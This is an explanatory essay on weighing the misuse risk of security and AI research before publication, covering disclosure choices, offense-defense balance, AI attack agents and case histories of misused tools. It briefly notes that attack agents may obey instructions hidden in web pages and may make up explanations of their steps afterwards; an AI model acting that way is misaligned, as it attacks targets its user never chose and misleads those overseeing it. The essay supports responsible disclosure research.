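# Judging how security and AI research could be misused before it is published

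## What is being assessed, and what can a researcher choose to do?

Dual-use research is meant for a good purpose, but its results can also do harm. In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter trace the term from nuclear research in the 1950s, through worries about biological weapons in the 1970s, to software. Governments first put export controls on encryption. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on trade in arms and dual-use goods, added tools for breaking into computers. Some scholars object that information technology is too general-purpose to be grouped with fissile material and biological viruses, since it injures nobody directly. This objection applies better to a database or a chat program than to software written to break into other people's machines.

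In computer security, the usual way to prove that a system is weak is to break it, and the proof may help criminals as well as the people who run the system. Before publishing, researchers therefore try to estimate whether someone could turn a result into a cyberattack and how much damage would follow. Developers of AI models face the same task, because a model that is good at writing and debugging code can often find and exploit flaws in it.

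### An invented team and its program

A hypothetical university team has written a program that turns software fixes into working attacks. The team tests it on an application that opens image files. The application reads the picture's size from a number in each file without checking it, so a false number can make the application write data into memory it should not change. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The application's maker learns of the flaw and issues a patch, a corrected version that checks the number first. The team's program compares the two versions, finds the added check and works out which files the check would reject, because those files still harm the old version.

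Suppose one of them crashes the old application. The team then has a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that an attack is possible but usually not a finished weapon. Getting from a crash to control of the computer takes more work, and for some flaws nobody can do it. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In this case, a working exploit would be a file that lets its sender run commands on the victim's machine. The team's program is itself an offensive tool, meaning software that carries out attacks or parts of them, often for authorised testing.

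By this point the flaw is public, but many users have not installed the patch. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day. The patch gap, which is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching the affected devices, can be long. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Almost two months after its disclosure, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. N-days account for more than 80% of the flaws that the security company Flashpoint lists as exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*.

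A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no patch exists. The team's program might find one while looking for something else. People use the term loosely, as CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* points out. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find flaws work with software vendors.

The invented team has real counterparts. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first public demonstration of generating exploits automatically from patches. They used patches for five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes. The security firm Errata Security disputed the word "exploit" almost at once in a blog post, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), objecting that a fully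 functional attack takes many steps and that the researchers had automated one of them, in certain cases. Both sides had a point, because Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a stated safety rule as an exploit, regardless of what an attacker could then do with it.

The newer experiment measured triggering a flaw separately from taking control of the target. Wijayadi and colleagues gave AI agents 100 pairs of old and patched versions of real programs, without source code or any description of the flaw. The best agent triggered the flaw in 88 cases and took control of the target in 20, so counting every triggered flaw as a successful attack would have overstated its success more than fourfold. When the researchers rebuilt those 20 programs with standard protections switched on, the agent succeeded against two. The tests used old flaws and isolated machines, so they do not show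 how often such attacks would work against systems in use.

### A flaw, a tool and a general capability

The team's paper could put three different things into the world, and it need not make the same decision about all of them.

Knowledge of a software flaw applies to one product and becomes less useful to an attacker as users install the fix, so the main question is whether the maintainer has had time to repair the software and users have had time to update it. The researcher can also report the flaw to the maintainer before publishing.

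A reusable tool has no such natural end, because the team's program will also work on next month's patches and on products the team has never looked at. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) develops this point for attack agents, AI programs that choose and carry out the steps of a break-in themselves. A researcher who writes an exploit for a single flaw can wait until the vendor has patched it, but one who builds an agent that will attack any target its user chooses has no vendor to warn or patch to wait for. The risk then depends on who could operate the tool, against what, and with how little skill.

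Such tools can also improve after release. An attack agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. Any user can swap in a newer model. Happe and colleagues report that one agent's results improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared around November 2025. A test on the day of publication would have missed nearly all of that improvement. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) examined 54 papers that introduced attack agents and found only two that said better models would make misuse worse.

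Even the developer of a general AI model may not know what there is to assess. The model may be able to attack systems even if nobody designed it to, and the skill that turns a patch into an exploit also helps to write the patch. The developer has to test what the model can do, then decide who may use it. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. A company that keeps the parameters and sells access can watch for abuse and cut users off, but its filters can also block legitimate users. Happe and colleagues recount that after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the platform's staff used an open-weight model to investigate because the commercial model they preferred had refused the work on security grounds.

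### Why anyone publishes attacks

Defenders cannot plan for attacks they do not know about. When Brumley and colleagues did their work, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch. If an exploit takes minutes to make from a patch, whoever receives the patch first can attack most of the other machines before they update. The researchers showed that the attack worked, and used this to argue for changing how vendors distribute patches. A vendor can also use the same techniques to find which of its bugs are dangerous enough to fix first.

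Publication also pushes vendors to fix flaws. Under the older tradition of full disclosure, researchers published everything at once to force vendors to act. This harmed users, and Errata Security recalls the anger of people whose systems were attacked before they could patch them. Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, tries to keep the pressure on vendors while reducing the harm to users. Official advice now favours it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, acknowledges that suppliers' own testing may not find every flaw. It also tells suppliers to avoid blanket secrecy agreements and silent fixes, since users are much less likely to install an update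 when they don't know what it repairs.

Another reason to release code is that other people must be able to check the result. Readers can settle a question like the 2008 dispute over what counted as an exploit much faster if they have the code. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, will accept a paper for its 2027 meeting only on condition that all the code and data that can be made public are released, though it allows exceptions for "adversarial risk". The exception matters because releasing code undoes some precautions. For instance, a toolmaker may stop a program from running against public web addresses, but anyone with the source code can remove the restriction, as *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025) notes in a review of such tools.

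### The choices, and which of them the team can undo

CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes no disclosure, limited disclosure and full disclosure. A research team has more options, because it can choose a different level of disclosure for each of the paper, the code, the data and the model.

| Choice | What outsiders get | What the team can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Paper, code and data | Nothing; copies stay in circulation |
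| Paper without code | The method and the results | It can add the code later but cannot take back the method |
| Delay | Nothing until a date or an event, such as a fix | It can move the date, unless the result leaks |
| Redaction | A paper without the targets, key steps or raw records | It can restore the missing parts; readers may work them out first |
| Gated access | The tool, model or data, for approved users only | It can close accounts on a service it runs but cannot recall copies |
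| Staged release | A limited version or a small group first, more later | It can stop before the next stage but cannot reverse the last one |
| Withholding | Nothing, or a bare statement that the result exists | It can publish at any time |
| Not building it | Nothing | It can start later |

Authors often don't explain their choice. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined, 39% came with public code. Another 11% came without the full code but included the instructions that steer the AI model, which may be much of what an imitator needs. Only 7% cited security reasons for withholding the code or limiting access, and 43% did not mention availability.

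Delay is the most familiar restraint. For the 2027 conference, USENIX will hold an accepted paper until opening day if its authors ask, a wait of almost seven months for the earliest batch. But a longer delay is not always safer. CISA warns that attackers may find the same flaw independently during a long embargo, and that a secret shared among many parties tends to leak.

Researchers can redact a paper or release only part of the work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) presents anonymised results and aggregate analyses but leaves out the private targets, the exploit instructions and the raw records of what the agents did. It acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot fully rerun the work. For *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to its detector, the researchers published the detector but withheld the attack program. They were also preparing a version of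 the attack program that leaves out the weapon parts rather than disabling them, since a user can turn a disabled part back on.

Gated access can apply to the research itself. Wijayadi and colleagues ran their main experiments under programmes in which AI companies switch off safeguards for approved users. Conference reviewers can also examine, in confidence, code that researchers never release to the public.

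Withholding is rarer and, in principle, temporary. CERT/CC advises that disclosure is generally right, but that a finder may hold back a flaw if its use could endanger lives or cause severe economic harm. The finder may then withhold it, with no fixed deadline, until enough of the vulnerable systems have been patched or retired. The finder should reconsider if there is evidence that attackers already know of the flaw. A team can also decide not to build the tool, but it must then judge the risk when it knows least, since Riebe and colleagues observe that harmful uses become easier to assess as a technology develops.

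Happe and colleagues want publishers to require authors to assess a release's safeguards, its relative value to attackers and defenders, and whether they could reverse it. As the table shows, a team that holds something back can still release it next month, but can do very little to undo a release. This favours caution when a few weeks of testing could resolve the doubt. It is a weaker argument for waiting indefinitely, because if attackers break in while defenders go without a warning, later publication will not repair the damage.

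### Two estimates and a comparison

Every assessment needs estimates of how likely misuse is and how much damage it would do. The likelihood depends on whether people with a motive can obtain the result, make it work and expect to gain from it. The damage depends on what they can reach and how quickly the victims recover. One can be high while the other is low. Many criminals would want an exploit for a popular home router, but most of the resulting break-ins might be minor. Few people could or would use an attack on a power station's control system, but a single success might be disastrous.

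Both estimates have to be relative to what would happen if the team did not publish. The aim is to measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the published result than with what was already available. CERT/CC notes that adversaries can discover vulnerabilities without any help from a disclosure, so publication should not be blamed for every later break-in. It also notes that many vulnerabilities may never be used in an attack, so a team should not assume that somebody would have found the flaw anyway.

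The uplift from the invented team's program depends heavily on the year. In 2008 the alternative was a skilled person studying patches by hand, which Errata Security says hackers had been doing for a while. The program would have made this work faster and let more people do it. By late 2026 the alternative includes commercial AI agents. The best one in the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues cost about $28 and took a little over two hours per task. If the team's program succeeded no more often but cost a few cents, the main uplift would be the lower price. Those agents ran with their safeguards off, however, so this baseline may overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them.

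Circumstances will change even if the team does not publish. If a rival group is going to release the same program in six months, the team's publication brings the misuse forward by six months, and the assessment should count only the effects of the earlier date. Without publication, defenders would also lack the result for those six months, so publishing may prevent some attacks as well as enable others.

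An experiment can measure part of this. Wijayadi and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 20 tasks with and without the patched version of the software, and it took control of five targets with the patch and two without. That comparison measures how much a patch helps an attacker, though the sample is small and the difference is only three tasks. To judge its own program, the team would need a similar trial in which people of differing skill attempt the same attacks, some with the program and some with only the tools already available to them.

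## What makes a published result more useful to attackers than to defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, not the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A result that helps attackers more than defenders may therefore still be worth publishing.

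### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers little help if they would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from one another. A state intelligence service, for instance, may employ people who could write the invented team's program. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers alone, because many others have less talent and computing power.

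Attackers might also get the knowledge from another research group. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this possibility and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise each group could justify publishing by saying that another group would publish anyway. Their rule conflicts with measuring uplift, which accounts for what other groups are likely to publish. A team forecasting the consequences of its own paper needs to measure uplift, but a conference writing rules for hundreds of papers does not, because its rules also bind the other groups.

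Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack needs, while others contain only a first step, and completing the attack takes money and further expertise. For example, a working exploit from the hypothetical team's program is useless until someone gets the image file to a victim. Defensive work can also help attackers, since knowing how a detector works gives them a better chance of evading it.

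Moderately skilled attackers gain most from a published result, because the most skilled may not need it and the least skilled cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The team can move this zone by choosing what to release. A paper that describes only the method would mainly help good programmers who had not thought of it. A finished program that needs only a patch as input would also help script kiddies, people who run other people's tools without understanding them. Withholding the code therefore hinders unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, who can rebuild it from the paper. This protection may not last, because a paper without code often prompts others to write the missing tools.

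### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already know what a result shows. A warning about one hidden flaw among thousands is valuable to them, but a warning about an obvious misuse adds nothing. When the warning is new to them, its value depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. A website's owner can fix a flaw once for all its users, while some other fixes require millions of people to act.

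Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest example of a flaw that is expensive to fix is in door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, but he came from computer security, where publishing such a flaw was normal.

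Sometimes knowing how an attack works does not help anyone defend against it. The design of a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country in the 1960s build a bomb, but it would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

### Why software flaws often favour disclosure and AI research may not

By these criteria, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe see a reasonable case for disclosure once the vendor has had time to prepare the patch, but they are somewhat optimistic about how quickly patches get installed. Some machines stay unpatched for months, as happened with Heartbleed, and publication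 mostly exposes them to attack until their owners update.

AI researchers had applied this reasoning to their own field. In 2019, for example, one of two students who had copied OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 criticised the company for delaying its release by several months, when a month is common in software disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe object that attacks using AI often exploit people's habits rather than flaws in code. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no vendor can patch. Telling the public to distrust what it hears or reads is a poor substitute for a patch, because people may then also distrust what is true.

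Automatic detection of AI-made material might help, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that attackers can train their systems against a published detector. They add that a detector for faked voices might require monitoring ordinary telephone calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. The defenders are also often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so publication helps them less than it helps a small group of criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argue from examples and do not measure the fraction.

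AI that finds and exploits software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Defenders can patch each flaw it finds, and they can run it on their own code first. But patching one flaw does not stop the AI from finding the next, so defenders depend on maintainers keeping up. Figures that Happe and colleagues collected suggest that some can. Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search its Firefox browser, counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Smaller projects have found it harder. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool in billions of devices, first received many worthless AI-written reports and then so many good ones that reading them took hours a day.

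### Three stages of evidence

A team can consider all these factors and still be guessing. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a way to gather evidence on whether people will use a given system for a given malicious purpose. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

| Stage | Question | Usual methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do it at all? | Experts or other AI models try to make it | The testers may fail where someone else would succeed |
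| Performance | How well, how reliably and at what cost? | Standard tests, experiments, comparison with other tools | Results may not hold outside the laboratory |
| Observed use | Do people misuse it in practice? | Account monitoring, investigations, incident databases | Evidence comes late, and attackers hide |

Goldstein and Sastry had general-purpose AI systems in mind, not programs built for one kind of attack, but the stages also suit the invented team. The team first has to name the misuse it is worried about, which here would be criminals breaking into the computers of people who have not yet installed a patch.

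Plausibility is easy to establish, because the program has already crashed the old image application. The team does not yet know whether the program can produce a file that takes control of the computer. Ten failed attempts would not prove that it can't, since better instructions, extra tools or more retries might work. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, which here would mean treating a near success as a success.

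The team next needs to measure how well the program performs, because a single success does not make it a useful tool. It would run the program on many patches and record how often it works, what each attempt costs and how much skill the operator needs. It would then compare the results with those of existing bug-finding software, one expert using that software and a larger group of experts. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise that lacked such a comparison. Students got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and the result impressed policymakers, but no one tested whether the chatbots were any better than a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results.

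Before release, the team has no evidence of how attackers use its own program, but it can look at how they use similar ones. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found attackers using a framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input. Attackers evidently want such a program, which makes misuse more likely, but some already have one, which reduces the uplift from another.

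After release, the team should record who misuses the program, for what and how often, because forecasts can be wrong about all three. Goldstein and Sastry recall that American analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the danger that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. A team that runs its program as a service can see misuse in its own logs, but if people can download the program, the team has to rely on investigators and journalists.

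### What happened to five published tools

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. In mid-August 2015, the Turkish programmer Utku Sen published the source code of Hidden Tear, a small example meant to teach people how ransomware works. Tripwire's *Hidden Tear Project* recounts that he foresaw some misuse. He took precautions: the program encrypted only files in a folder named "test", and a weakness in the encryption made the key recoverable. Sen told SecurityWeek that he put such backdoors in all his malware on purpose, to limit the harm from script kiddies.

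The first known misuse came in early November 2015, less than three months later, when criminals attacked web servers running Linux. By early February 2016 the security company Kaspersky had found 24 further variants, described in Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs*. In one of the earliest, somebody had simply removed the restriction to the test folder. The copycats did not fix the deliberate weakness, so researchers could recover files for free. Kaspersky saw few victims.

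Attackers who lack the skill to write ransomware may also be unable to undo the damage it does. Some copycats were so careless that they did not keep the keys, or sent them to a placeholder web address, so paying the ransom would not have helped. Kaspersky thought the files could still be recovered with some computation, while Tripwire's guest author wrote that data encrypted by some of these variants was permanently lost.

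Sen used a different safeguard in his second project, EDA2. He left holes in the software that attackers would run on their server so that he could get in and fetch the victims' keys. The criminals behind a strain named Magic put that server on a free hosting service, which deleted it along with the keys. SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware* reports that the criminals, who seemed to have kept the keys, offered to help the victims for free if Sen took his projects down, and that he agreed. By then other people had copies of the projects. Christiaan Beek of the antivirus company McAfee said that almost 30% of the new ransomware the firm found in June 2017 came from Hidden Tear.

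Defenders gained little from the project, which Kaspersky said had "completely missed its purpose" because researchers did not need it to understand ransomware. The weakness saved some victims' files. But it reduced harm overall only if the copycats would otherwise have used stronger ransomware, and many of them do not seem capable of that.

**Mimikatz** extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer that an intruder has already entered. Benjamin Delpy, a French security researcher, created it in 2007, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz*. QOMPLX (2020), a security company, dates its first release to 2011, which is the date that matters for misuse. Delpy called it "a little tool to play with Windows security", according to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?* (2019). Wired's 2017 history of the tool says that he had told Microsoft about the weakness and that the company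 did not regard it as a serious flaw.

Wired reported that intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, used Mimikatz within months of its release. In 2017 the makers of NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world, combined Mimikatz with attack code leaked from the US National Security Agency. Defenders gained more from Mimikatz than from Hidden Tear. Professional testers adopted it, and Microsoft later changed Windows so that it no longer kept readable passwords in memory by default. But that fix took years, and the tool was available to attackers throughout.

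**Cobalt Strike** is a commercial program that lets testers imitate an intruder inside a customer's network. Its makers relied on selling it only to legitimate customers to prevent misuse, but criminals stole older versions and cracked them so that they run without a licence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*. TechTarget dates this abuse to 2012, the year the program was released.

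In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft, they took over more than 80% of its IT system before demanding a ransom. Microsoft also counts attempts to infect about 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years. In April 2023 Microsoft, the program's owner Fortra and an association of health organisations began legal and technical action against these copies. Two years later Fortra reported that the number in circulation had fallen by 80% (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*). The figure is Fortra's own and covers only one tool, so criminals may have switched to others. Fortra also had legal rights over the copies, which people who give code away usually lack. Legitimate testers could use the program throughout.

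On 26 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first known ransomware to use an AI model to write its code during an attack. PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. The lead researcher, Md Raz, told CyberScoop (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*) that during final tests his team had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and shares them with security companies. ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. On 3 September, ESET added a correction to its article *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025). The article also says that ESET had not seen the program in actual attacks.

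The team's paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), says that "no usable ransomware samples were released". That is hard to reconcile with the upload, since ESET obtained working parts of the program for both Windows and Linux. The team took other, more solid precautions, running its experiments on isolated machines and withholding scripts and records of the program's exchanges with the model. The prototype also could not break into a computer, spread to others or hide for long, so an attacker would have had to add those abilities. Defenders got an early warning and some advice, such as watching for unexpected connections to AI services. Raz called the accidental publicity a stroke of luck because it got people discussing defences, but it also led people to believe wrongly for a week that criminals had built the program.

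HexStrike-AI, a framework released in 2025 for authorised testing, coordinates AI agents that look for flaws and try to exploit them. Check Point's *HexStrike-AI* reports that within hours of the release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking products. They claimed it cut the time for an attack from days to under ten minutes.

The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, goes further and says that the tool led directly to the exploitation of those flaws. But the headline of the article listed under that entry is about criminals boasting. Boasts within hours are useful evidence of interest, but they do not show that the tool worked. Evidence of a benefit to defenders is just as thin. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework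 abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* notes that testers can use HexStrike-AI too, but that does not show how many flaws they found and fixed with it.

A misuse rate calculated from these five histories would be unreliable. People remember a security tool partly because criminals used it, and a tool that nobody misused leaves no incident reports. A fair estimate would start from a complete list, such as the 54 papers on attack agents that Happe and Cito examined, and count how many of those tools attackers used. The incident record has a similar bias. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used or may have used AI, warns that its counts reflect what people noticed and reported, which may differ from what happened.

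### How well can anyone forecast the exploitation of a single flaw?

The data are much better for individual flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by an international association of security response teams called FIRST, estimates each day the probability that attackers will try to exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on past attacks to identify which features of a flaw tend to precede exploitation.

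A test published in 2023 measured how well the third version of EPSS, a computer model, predicts which software flaws attackers will exploit. At the cut-off that best balanced false alarms against misses, about 79% of the flaws that the model flagged were exploited in the following month, and it caught about 68% of all the flaws exploited that month. Defenders who instead treated every flaw with a high severity score as urgent would have caught more, about 82%. But only about 4% of the flaws on their list would have been exploited, so they would have spent most of their effort on flaws that nobody attacked.

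This accuracy is good for deciding what to patch first, but less helpful for deciding what to publish. EPSS covers only flaws that already have an entry in the public catalogue, so it cannot score a zero-day or a tool. Its scores also depend partly on whether exploit code is publicly available. If the invented team looked up the image application's flaw before publishing, the score would therefore leave out the effect of the team's own release, which is what the team wants to know. The team could look at how scores changed after others released code for similar flaws. But a rise would not prove that the release caused the attacks, because researchers may prefer to write exploits for flaws that attackers were going to use anyway.

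### Why AI agents are harder to judge

Happe and colleagues argue that attack agents are open-ended in their behaviour, their impact and their users. A conventional scanner does much the same thing on every run, while an agent may choose different steps each time, and its explanation of a step may be made up afterwards. An agent's impact is open-ended because it is not tied to one flaw. It may also obey instructions hidden in a web page it reads, and so attack a target its user never chose. The range of users is open-ended because people without training can now operate such tools, or have an AI model write new ones.

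Older tools had one of these properties, but something else usually limited the risk. A scanner can have unpredictable effects on the delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people can reach that equipment. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, gave many more people access to attacks, but its exploits were a known set and the operator picked the target. Happe and colleagues say they know of no earlier class of offensive tool in which all three limits were missing.

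Older tools were also unpredictable to some extent. NotPetya's makers did not control where it went, and anybody could download Mimikatz. A team can still test an agent that behaves unpredictably, by running it a hundred times and reporting how often it did something harmful. The agent's impact and users are harder to assess, because the team cannot try every target and doesn't know who will download the agent or which future model they will connect to it. A sensible assessment would therefore give a range, along with the model and level of skill the team assumed.

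As evidence of misuse, Happe and colleagues cite two cases from July 2026. They describe JadePuffer as the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by an AI model, and they say somebody used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. Their source for both is BleepingComputer, whose headline on the Thai case says an AI agent was "used to automate" the attack. That is a weaker claim, since a person may still have chosen the target and stepped in along the way. Of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents*, the AI ran only 25 on its own. It ran 67 with some human direction and only assisted in the other 197. Two or more independent publishers had reported just 57 of the 289.

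Two later cases are more relevant to publication because the attackers used tools released for testing. The security company ThreatBook withdrew its free attack framework in November 2026 after criminals abused it, but other people's copies remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Microsoft has linked the same framework to a break-in at an internet provider, in which the intruders reached subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

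The other framework, ARTEX, is no longer on the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers later found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that 90% of them first appeared after the removal. The researchers counted internet addresses, so one operator may account for several, and some may belong to testers with permission. Even so, people almost certainly kept installing the tool after its removal.

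## How can the likely damage be put into numbers?

Reports of misuse can show a team that criminals want programs like its own, but seldom how much the victims lost. To weigh those losses against the benefit to defenders, the team needs both in the same unit, which in practice is money. For ordinary attacks the estimate is a single multiplication:

Extra expected loss = N × a × (s1 − s0) × L × T

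| Term | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| N | Attackers who would use the result | 200 |
| a | Attempts each of them makes per year | 2 |
| s1 − s0 | Chance of success with the result, minus the chance without it | 5 percentage points |
| L | Loss per successful attack | $500,000 |
| T | Years until attackers would have the knowledge anyway, or defences make it useless | 0.5 |

The figures are made up for the hypothetical team's program. Two hundred attackers who each try twice a year make 400 attempts. With an uplift of five percentage points, 20 more of those attempts succeed. Over half a year, that is ten extra break-ins, at a total cost of $5 million.

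The formula assumes that the same people make the same number of attempts whether or not the team publishes. But a free program may also attract new attackers. If the chance of success rises from 5% to 10% and the number of attackers doubles to 400, there would be 80 successful attacks a year instead of 20, and the extra loss over half a year would be $15 million. When publication changes several terms at once, the team should calculate the total loss with and without publication and take the difference.

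Suppose that publication also brings a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Multiplying the two adds $10 million to the original $5 million, so an event that will almost certainly not occur makes up two thirds of the total. The team has no evidence to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% or 1% chance, yet the total would be $6 million at 0.01% and $105 million at 1%. The total is also an average, while the actual loss would be either about $5 million or, very rarely, more than $10 billion. Reporting the two parts separately is more informative.

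The team then subtracts the losses that defenders avoid because of the publication. If the paper prevents eight break-ins by persuading people to update early, the routine loss falls from $5 million to $1 million. If it prevents twelve, publishing saves a net $1 million. AI companies need to make the same subtraction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among member companies, tells developers to weigh how their models help defenders.

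### What a severity score leaves out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, but the rating is only a rough guide to damage. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, for example whether the attack works over a network and whether the victim has to do anything. It also reflects how much a successful attack harms the secrecy, integrity and availability of the affected system.

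The basic CVSS score leaves out most of the formula. It does not depend on how many people run the software, how many attackers are interested or what an hour of downtime costs. A flaw in a program with 300 users can have the same score as one in software that most hospitals rely on. An organisation can adjust the score to suit its own network, but the adjusted score does not count the losses of everyone else, such as customers who never ran the software. The scale is not proportional either, so a flaw rated 10 does not do twice the damage of one rated 5. The test of EPSS also showed that attackers leave most highly rated flaws alone. And because CVSS rates individual flaws, the team's program would have no score.

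*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), discusses an attack produced by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The attack works over a network and takes full control of computers running the FreeBSD operating system, without any action by the victim. Technically, the flaw it exploits is about as severe as a flaw can be. Halstead and Righetti still do not count the attack among the exploits that could cause a worldwide disaster, because too few computers run FreeBSD.

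### The worst-case worm of 2004

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without further work by the attacker, so one release can do more damage than thousands of separate break-ins. In "A Worst-Case Worm" (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute tried to estimate the damage such a worm could do at worst. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, calls the calculation crude and says they wanted to know how seriously society should take the threat and how much it should spend on countering it.

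In one scenario, attackers working for a state use an unpublished flaw in Windows to spread a highly destructive worm across the United States. The newspaper Dawn quoted the damage estimate as "$50 billion or more in direct economic damage". Bradner (2004) reported that the worm could infect as many as 50 million computers, which works out at about $1,000 per computer.

That average depends on some large choices. Weaver and Paxson put the damage to home computers at zero, and Bradner reported that a colleague of theirs thought the total could be "substantially larger". Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, gave their full range as $52 billion to $103 billion. He also asked whether a worm would cost companies much extra if they already budgeted for rebuilding their Windows computers regularly. The question is fair, because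 the estimate should include only costs beyond the usual ones, but routine rebuilding does not recover lost data or replace the revenue lost in a week without orders.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack code written by the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many machines did not have it, and within about two months two worms had used the code. WannaCry, which apparently came from North Korea, was ransomware. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, also encrypted files but gave victims no way to recover them. This episode is the nearest thing to a historical test of what happens when a very powerful exploit becomes public, although the code was leaked and no researcher had weighed the benefits of publishing it.

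Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry. Their main source for NotPetya is a study by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added up the losses that eight companies had reported and got $1.8 billion. They then compared those companies' customers with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost profits. The total may be too high, because some of the lost sales went to competitors or were only delayed. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. The White House adviser who gave the widely quoted figure of $10 billion never published a calculation. When Halstead and Righetti started instead from a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the damage to his country's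 economy, they got only $2.6 billion.

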